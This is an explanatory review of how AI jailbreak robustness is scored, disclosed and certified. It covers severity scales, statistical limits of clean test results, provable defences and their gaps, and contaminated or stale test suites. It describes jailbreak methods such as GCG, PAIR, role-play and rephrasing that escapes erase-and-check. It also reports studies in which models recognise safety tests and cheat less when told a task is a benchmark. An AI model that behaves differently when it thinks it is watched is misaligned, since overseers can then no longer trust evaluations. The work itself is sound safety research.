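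The main complaint is that a CVSS score leaves out context, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. A later system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS lets organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure that includes more context.

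CJS has a similar gap. None of its four axes covers what the model can reach, although a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls live infrastructure. The axes also leave out whether anyone is using the jailbreak, which Anthropic's response plan does cover. The plan's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, and Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed a jailbreak of that class.

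The comparison with CVSS is imperfect, because thousands of organisations must each decide which software flaws to patch, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak once for all its users. A severity score that lacks context is therefore less of a problem for a developer scheduling fixes than for a customer deciding how much access to give an agent.

Resilient Cyber also warns that every developer and regulator could invent a separate scale. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* had already borrowed from CVSS to rank jailbreak methods. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter suggests that OWASP is well suited to host a jailbreak scale, though its author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS.

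### Who grades, and who sets the deadline

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November 2026. The system's criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A Forum scale could give most large American developers a shared vocabulary, but it would not by itself make the graders independent, since all six firms develop models.

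In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the present arrangements lack independence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that even with those contacts, developers contest how severe a finding is, decide alone when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a jailbreak as less serious than it is. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level only partly addresses this, because the same company can set the scores that determine that level.

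Outsiders usually cannot check the grades. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. The developer grades each report against criteria that participants cannot see. Anthropic also forbids them from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has repaired them. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not know whether they are allowed to warn the other companies.

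Elsewhere there may be no proper channel for reporting a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence.

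Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. Google maintains that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines and don't suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's fix in June partly supports them, since it took less than three weeks, but it targeted one technique and caused more wrongful refusals.

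Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale and want similar scales for other dangers. They also praise the channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that Anthropic opened after the export controls. The channel pays nothing, but anyone may use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Users may also warn other developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made this channel more open than its weapons programme because of government pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous.

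They propose that researchers be able to appeal a grade to an independent expert, and that a developer's senior managers sign off on any decision to overrule the expert. Published totals would then show whether a company habitually marked findings down. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to grade reports and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. It would set a limited period for repairs, after which the finder could publish, and would report how long each model's repairs took.

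The CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into the center's process, though participation is voluntary for developers. A body that graded jailbreaks would have to do more than pass on reports. To judge capability gain, its experts would have to see the dangerous output and compare it with what other current models can do.

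## What a clean result proves

FAR.AI's static attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing. OpenAI may have fixed those jailbreaks before FAR.AI ran its test, but others probably remained, given that the experts had succeeded in every round.

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, provided that someone can reproduce it and has checked that the answer is harmful. A clean result, in which no attack succeeds, proves only that these attacks failed on these requests under these settings. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) likewise argue in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that if an image classifier's defence has no proof behind it, the most anyone can say is that a specific attack failed. Timm and colleagues also write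 that passing their own test "does not guarantee a secure model".

### The rule of three

A clean result does limit how common successful attacks can be. Suppose that a share *p* of all possible attacks would succeed, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. Each one fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

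(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and FAR.AI's cost ceiling is based on the same number. For the 1,000 attacks FAR.AI drew at random, the bound is 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 working combinations could remain. There may also be none, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to rule out either possibility.

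More testing reduces the bound slowly. After 10,000 attacks, 30,000 working combinations could remain. If only one combination worked, a tester sampling at random would have to try 95% of all the combinations to be 95% sure of finding it.

The *n* in the formula must count attacks, not prompts. FAR.AI first tried each attack on 40 attacker goals, so its 1,000 random attacks produced 40,000 answers per model. These answers are not independent trials, because an attack that works on one goal is more likely to work on others. Dividing 3 by 40,000 would make the result look 40 times stronger than it is.

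The bound is also looser for any one kind of attack. FAR.AI spread the random attacks evenly over 23 ways of carrying the harmful request, which leaves about 43 attacks for each. Zero successes in 43 trials gives an upper bound of about 7%. A model could therefore pass despite a serious weakness to, for example, one kind of fictional document.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the judges recognise every universal jailbreak they see. If they recognised only half, the bound would double to 0.6%, or 600,000 combinations. FAR.AI has no figure for the judges' miss rate on the two models that passed.

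### Attackers do not draw at random

Even the 0.3% figure applies only to attacks drawn the way FAR.AI drew them. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, so someone drawing at random would need about 55 tries to find one. FAR.AI's expert chose attacks that used the same 67 techniques, and 46% of those were universal, so about two tries would have been enough.

The expert's 500 attacks also failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One person chose those attacks under FAR.AI's rules, so they are not a random sample of what skilled people would try, and we cannot use the rule of three to bound what experts can do. At most, the resulting upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate would apply to further attacks that the same person chose in the same way.

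Adaptive attackers also learn from the target's answers. A lock with eight dials of ten digits has 100 million combinations, so 1,000 random guesses will almost certainly fail, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 80 tries. A language model rarely gives such clear feedback, but attackers can still learn from a partly compliant answer which changes help. Attackers can also use techniques that are not on the tester's list, and sampling more from the list cannot put a bound on how often those techniques succeed.

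### Rare failures at scale

A failure can also be too rare to appear in a test and still happen often in use. Suppose a model gives forbidden help in one use in a million. A test of 1,000 uses would be clean 99.9% of the time, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. Most of them work at Anthropic. They point out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Their method has four steps:

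1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They call this the elicitation probability.
2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line there.
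4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000, for example, would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

Under this rule, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest query by the same factor. If the riskiest of 100 queries succeeds once in a million attempts and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10,000, then −log *p* in base 10 falls from 6 to 4, or by a third. Two more reductions by a third give 2.67 and 1.78, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries would succeed about 0.2% of the time and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

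To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast what would happen with tens of thousands, and compared the results with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

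| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the riskiest query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, as were 86% of those that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A developer who relies on an underestimate may release an unsafe model.

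The researchers also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because small risks add up over many queries.

Most of these figures are for the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful instructions, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller and more realistic check, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

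The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of query after release as the tester did, and that nobody adapts to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a million-fold increase. They expect the method to work at that scale, but a line fitted to ten points could easily be wrong when extended that far. The method is best suited to accidents and unskilled misuse, and it cannot set a limit on what a determined attacker will find.

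*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed for the first step. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from that version, then weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it measures the risk of a given query but doesn't show which queries attackers will send.

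### A guarantee for images

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. The best-known method for image classifiers is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest possible guarantee of its kind. It turns any classifier into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The strength of the noise is σ.
2. Let the original classifier label all the copies.
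3. Return the most common label.

Suppose that the most common label has a probability of at least *p*₁ under this noise, and every other label at most *p*₂. The new classifier then gives the same label to every image within a distance

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. For scale, a distance of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 3% of their range.

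The guarantee works because most noisy copies of a slightly altered image could equally have come from the original. A small change therefore cannot overturn a clear majority.

The guarantee covers every altered image within the radius, however the attacker found it. It does not cover images beyond the radius, and the label it protects may be wrong. Because the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, the guarantee also has a small chance of error, which the defender can choose in advance. The defender can rely on sampling because the defender draws the noise. FAR.AI's sample could not support a similar claim, because attackers choose their own attacks.

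The protection reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was both correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images, and it was correct on 67% without any attack. For a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12% and 44%.

### A guarantee for prompts

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee for a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. It targets attacks that add a string of odd tokens to a harmful request. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows:

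1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until *d* tokens are gone.
3. If the filter flags any of these versions, treat the prompt as harmful.

Suppose that the filter flags a harmful request *P* by itself. If an attacker adds up to *d* tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is exactly *P*, so the procedure must flag the longer prompt too. No choice of added tokens can prevent this. Over a set of harmful requests,

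share flagged under any such attack ≥ share that the filter flags without an attack.

The tester can therefore measure the guarantee with plain harmful requests alone, without any attacks. A filter built on Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held back for testing. By the rule of three, zero misses in 120 trials are still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%, even on requests of the same kind.

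The same reasoning works if the attacker inserts a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, or scatters single tokens through it, but the defender then has many more versions to check. A 30-token prompt has about 770,000 versions with one to six tokens missing. Kumar and colleagues' faster filter took 28 seconds per prompt to check for up to six scattered tokens, although their prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. Each extra version is also another chance to flag a harmless request by mistake. When the procedure erased tokens only from the end, both filters still accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts.

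Kumar and colleagues get a stronger result than smoothing would give because they only need to stop harmful requests from passing as harmless. An attacker gains nothing by making a harmless request look harmful, so the method can treat a prompt as harmful if even one version of it with tokens erased is flagged. A majority vote across the versions would protect only against added strings no longer than half the maximum number of erased tokens.

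### Why rephrasing escapes these guarantees

Erase-and-check's guarantee covers prompts that contain *P* plus a limited number of extra tokens. If *P* is "Tell me how to break into a house", the guarantee still applies when an attacker adds 20 nonsense tokens. It does not apply to "My grandfather was a burglar. How would he have got in here?", because erasing tokens from that prompt cannot produce *P*. The filter may still catch the new wording, but only testing can show whether it does.

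Many of the techniques in FAR.AI's test fall outside the set for similar reasons. Encoding a request replaces its tokens. A fictional document may leave the request intact but surround it with hundreds of tokens, far more than the procedure could erase in practice. Kumar and colleagues leave attacks that change the request itself to future work.

A small distance between two images usually means that people see the same thing in both, but text has no such measure. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The attacker also has no reason to keep the change small, since nobody needs to mistake the new prompt for the old one.

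Recent work has improved the guarantees without removing this limit. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the answers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its certificate. If each copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability *q*, the chance that at least half of *N* copies fail is

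Σ C(*N*, *t*) × *q*^*t* × (1 − *q*)^(*N*−*t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*.

With ten copies and *q* = 0.8, this is 99.4%. *q* is calculated on the assumption that the attacker's string always stops working once at least *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows a small share of exceptions, ε. This assumption is more believable, but *k* and ε are specific to a particular string, so they must be estimated again for each new attack.

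Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, remove tokens at random from the part of the prompt that an attacker can change. They report that this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. The 1.2% was measured on that one kind of attack. The paper's certificate, a mathematical guarantee, covers any attack, but only up to a limited number of changed tokens.

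Guarantees weaken further over a conversation. If a defence has an independent 99% chance of holding on each turn, it has only about a 61% chance of holding through 50 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) seeks better bounds for whole conversations.

A guarantee about a model's output does not depend on how the prompt is phrased. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) bound the probability that a model with a narrow job, such as customer support, will produce text outside its subject, even under attack. This bound suits a support bot that has no reason to discuss explosives. It would help much less with a chemistry assistant, whose harmful and harmless answers belong to the same subject, or with a general chatbot.

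### Arguments that no safeguard can be complete

Some researchers argue that certain kinds of complete protection are impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that a model can always be prompted into bad behaviour if three premises hold:

- The probabilities that the model assigns to text are a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Training may have made the weight *w* of the bad component tiny, but not zero.
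- The bad component behaves badly on average after any prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
- The two components remain distinguishable. On average, each new sentence written by the bad component raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by more than a fixed amount β, however much text came before.

The attacker writes a prompt in the style of the bad component. Each sentence makes it more probable, given the text so far, that the bad component is the one writing, until the model continues in the same way. To bring the model's average score within ε of γ, a prompt of

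(1/β) × (ln(1/*w*) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is long enough. If *w* is about two in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds fewer than two sentences. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one also lengthens the necessary prompt only slightly.

The proof is sound, so the dispute is about its premises. The first is easy to accept, since almost any model gives some probability to bad text. The other two assume much more. A safety-trained model might go back to refusing no matter what came before, and then it would have no component that stays bad after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues leave open how well the mixture describes real models. They could not extract a bad component from one, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its text as prompts. After a few sentences, the safety-trained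 version began to behave badly too. That supports the mechanism, but they tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, not help with weapons.

The result also covers only the next sentence, whereas useful instructions may take pages. It doesn't account for separate filters. It applies to models that users influence only through prompts, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that methods which control a model's internal activity as it writes may do better. They also note that a limit on prompt length could protect a well-trained model. Finally, a model that never learned how to make a weapon cannot explain how, even if a prompt makes it misbehave.

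*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, 2025) extends the argument to filters. It proves that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also proves that filtering outputs is computationally infeasible in some settings. These results do not show that the filters on any particular commercial model must fail.

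Neither argument accounts for how much effort an attack takes. If a successful prompt exists but takes a skilled team months to find, the safeguards still stop most people. That is a reason to measure the attacker's effort even if perfect protection is impossible.

### Claims that a clean result can support

A clean result shows that a dated version of a system withstood named attacks, at a stated budget and under a stated judge. In July 2026, for example, none of 1,500 static attacks on Claude Fable 5 passed FAR.AI's three-stage test. The techniques came mostly from public sources, so people who copy or recombine attacks they find online would probably struggle to get past the model's safeguards.

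The same zero is much stronger evidence that Fable 5 resists these attacks better than Gemini does. In the random sample, 1.8% of attacks worked on Gemini. If 1.8% of all the combinations worked on Fable 5, the chance of no successes in 1,000 random attacks would be 0.982^1000, or about one in 77 million. Sampling chance therefore cannot explain the gap between the two models, although 1,000 attacks are far too few to show that Fable 5 is secure.

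Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero, so FAR.AI's count cannot rank them. The true share of working combinations could be 0.2% for one and zero for the other. To separate them, a tester would need to use stronger attacks or count the hours until an expert gets past the safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

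## How a fixed test suite loses value over time

Developers learn what a fixed test suite contains, so a model's score can improve without the model becoming harder to misuse. A score can also go out of date when a company changes the system after testing.

### Patching published attacks

Well-known jailbreaks stop working first. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 forbidden requests, using an old role-play jailbreak called AIM. Eleven refused every request, so a tester who used only AIM could not have ranked those eleven against each other. No model had a perfect score when the researchers averaged the results over three published jailbreaks. The study did not investigate why AIM failed, but developers have had years to train against it.

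In *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), another public family of prompts, "Do Anything Now", succeeded 27.4% of the time on HarmBench requests, averaged over ten models. Prompts that the researchers generated with newer attack methods succeeded up to 81.8% of the time. The newer prompts also use different techniques, so patching probably explains only part of the gap.

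Attack techniques seem to stay effective longer than the specific prompts that use them. FAR.AI's rewritten versions of mostly public techniques still worked against two flagship models in July 2026. A tester would have to run the old and new wordings side by side to isolate the effect of patching.

Developers can also tailor a defence to a whole method of attack. The HarmBench team trained a model called R2D2 to withstand the GCG attack, which searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues report that R2D2 also resists other attacks that aim for the same phrase. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request without relying much on that phrase. A suite made up of attacks like GCG would therefore overstate R2D2's robustness.

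### Test items in the training data

Contamination means test items, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because public prompts spread into other datasets and web pages. HarmBench asks people not to tune on its test requests, but has no way to enforce this.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten filters on published prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate filter overall, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. One possible reason is that the published prompts were in its training data. Another is that many of the new prompts pose as business or research requests, which makes them harder to recognise. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points,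 but it probably did poorly on the published prompts too, since the filters detected only 3% to 50% of the new ones.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a detector had a perfect F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen items, its F1 score was zero, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones. But the detector was designed to spot prompt injection, and these items were plain harmful and harmless requests, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

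A cleaner check would be to split one collection of attacks at random, publish half and keep the rest private. If a later model resisted 95% of the published attacks and 80% of the private ones, a difference in difficulty could explain the gap only if the random split had happened to make the private half harder.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families.

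For StrongREJECT, one of the tests studied, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified at least 90% of the transcripts as tests, regardless of how the researchers worded the question. Chinese models are catching up in their ability to detect tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost none of it a few months earlier.

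These studies asked whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition. Developers' system cards give some evidence on whether they act on it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model remarked on being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company judged that recognition of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that the Mythos 5.2 card does not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The audits covered general behaviour and were not jailbreak tests.

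*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether two Claude models cheated less on a task when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. With that statement, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This independent study used a single environment, and its author calls the work tentative.

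Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models working as agents responded to warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A wrong description of the test's purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

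The most relevant evidence on refusals comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 35 open models on 200 HarmBench requests. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it instead added that the situation was real. If the models had refused more only because they expected a test, telling them the situation was real should have raised compliance. Perhaps either message makes a model more cautious.

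None of these studies measured whether recognising a test makes a model harder to jailbreak. The concern is still reasonable because the requests in jailbreak tests are easy to recognise, but nobody can yet say how much recognition distorts an attack success rate (ASR).

### Scores that belong to a date

Companies can change a hosted system at any time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card described safeguards that made the model less helpful to people building frontier language models. Willison (2026) drew attention to them the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. On 11 June, Anthropic changed how the safeguards behaved and revised the card, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). A test from release day and one from later that week could therefore have measured different systems under the same name.

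Anthropic disclosed the change in that case. When a developer does not disclose a change, outsiders have to infer it from repeated tests, as SecureBio did with its biology prompts.

Test results also depend on how the tester reaches the model. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request in Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the tester had set up a fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The same jailbreak test could therefore record a refusal through the API and an answer from Opus 4.8 through the coding tool.

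Even an open-weight model, whose weights stay the same, can give different results on different days. Many chat templates insert the current date into hidden text that the model reads before the user's message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only that date. On Llama 3.2 3B, switching to another plausible date stopped 15% to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks from working. The attack success rate did not necessarily fall by as much, since other attacks may work only on the new date. On ordinary benchmarks, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but most of these changes cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only about two points.

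None of the 11 evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. Fixing it is easy, and when the researchers held the date and all other settings constant, repeat runs produced identical text.

### Whether safety scores only track capability

A safety score can also rise because models are becoming more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on a dozen benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then calculated the rank correlation, as a percentage, between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety benchmark.

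Many safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Tests of adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberately difficult or malicious inputs, fell into two groups:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (reasoning questions chosen to fool older models) | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE (language questions with typos and rewording) | 65.5% |
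| AdvGLUE++ (the same idea with stronger attacks) | 45.8% |
| GCG jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| TAP (jailbreaks that a language model writes and refines) | −42.8% |

The first three tests measure whether a model still answers ordinary questions correctly after someone has made them harder, and more capable models naturally do better at this. Jailbreak tests measure whether the model refuses, and the more capable models of 2024 were, if anything, slightly less safe on those.

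Later studies also found that capability does not determine resistance to jailbreaks, but they did not confirm the negative correlation. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between capability and jailbreak safety across 21 models. In a larger set of 41 models, it was 0.34 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60). Models of similar capability from different developers also differed in safety. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that newer models were not consistently safer against jailbreaks. A better jailbreak score is therefore unlikely to result only from greater capability, though it may still come from training on the test.

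### Private and refreshed items

Keeping the test items private, as Gray Swan does, makes it harder for developers to train on them. But outsiders then cannot check whether the requests are harmful or whether the judge's verdicts are correct. Because the list was public, Chouldechova and colleagues could show that only one of ten "political activities" requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Private items also don't stay fully private, since testing a hosted model requires sending every prompt to the developer's servers. Testers could let independent reviewers inspect the current items under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old items after replacing them.

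Replacing items regularly limits the damage from leaks. Zhang and colleagues automated the work:

1. Existing attack methods turn 200 HarmBench requests into a large pool of jailbreak prompts, using four small open models as targets.
2. A selection rule picks the prompts that succeed on the most of these four models.
3. Every model under test then receives the same selected prompts.

Running the procedure again produces a new edition with little human effort. However, the choice of selection rule involves a trade-off between breaking models and telling them apart, because a prompt that breaks almost every model is little help in judging which is safer. Prompts chosen by the rule that produced the 81.8% success rate could confidently distinguish 71.1% of pairs of models. Prompts picked at random from the pool succeeded only 53.1% of the time but distinguished 86.7% of pairs.

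### Comparing old and new editions

If the attack success rate (ASR) rises from one edition of the test suite to the next, the models may have become less safe or the new items may be harder to withstand. Examination boards have the same problem when they write new questions each year, and they often solve it by repeating some old questions, called anchors, in the new exam.

Suppose that a jailbreak test keeps 50 requests, with their attacks, as anchors and replaces all the others. The average ASRs in this invented example are:

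| | Anchor items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 models on the 2026 edition | 20% | 20% |
| 2027 models on the 2027 edition | 10% | 25% |

Attacks on the anchors succeed half as often as before, so the models have improved. The new items are harder to withstand, which is why the last column alone suggests that models have become less safe.

Evaluators can also use the anchors to convert scores from one edition to the other. For the 2027 models, the odds of a successful attack are 10 to 90, or 1/9, on the anchors and 25 to 75, or 1/3, on the new items. The odds are therefore three times as high on the new items. If one model has an ASR of 40% on the new items, its odds are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Dividing by three gives 2/9, which corresponds to an ASR of about 18% on the 2026 scale.

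The conversion assumes that the new items triple the odds for every model, which may be wrong if a developer has patched one kind of attack. It also fails if the anchors leak. Suppose the 2027 models are no safer, and the ASR on the anchors fell from 20% to 10% only because developers had trained on them. Without the leak, the odds on the anchors would have been 1/4, and the new items would have raised them by a factor of only 4/3. The 40% ASR would then convert to odds of 1/2, or an ASR of 33%. The leak would therefore make that model look almost twice as safe as it is. Anchors are especially exposed to leaks because testers use them the longest.

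AI testers can give a new edition of a test to older models, which examination boards cannot do with last year's candidates. For example, testers can run the 2027 edition on an open-weight model from 2026, which cannot have trained on items that did not yet exist. This works less well for hosted models, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn them.

### Tests defined by kinds of attack

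Another way to renew a test is to keep the kinds of attack fixed and change the prompts. In February 2026, MLCommons published a taxonomy of single-message jailbreaks for this purpose. It assigns each attack to exactly one category, based on how the attack manipulates the model. Test designers are meant to write several variants for each category, using code that others can inspect and rerun, and to check the judge's accuracy on each kind of attack separately. MLCommons plans to revise the categories as new attacks appear. The taxonomy is a basis for future benchmarks and includes no scores.

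If the attack categories stayed fixed but the prompts changed each year, a developer who had patched last year's role-play prompts would face different ones this year, and the test would still report a result for role-play. The results would be comparable only if the new prompts were about as strong as the old ones, so this kind of test needs anchors too. Fixed categories also cannot reveal a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

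The rule that each attack belongs to one category may not suit the most effective attacks. FAR.AI's attacks combined techniques that rarely worked alone. A rule can still assign each combination to one category, but the label would omit much of what made the attack succeed.

### The case for keeping a fixed suite

A fixed test is better for some purposes. To find out whether a new version of a model is worse than the last, a developer needs to run the same test on both. *PandaGuard* found that Qwen3 could be less safe against jailbreaks than the older Qwen2.5, which testers might have missed if the two models had been tested with different attacks.

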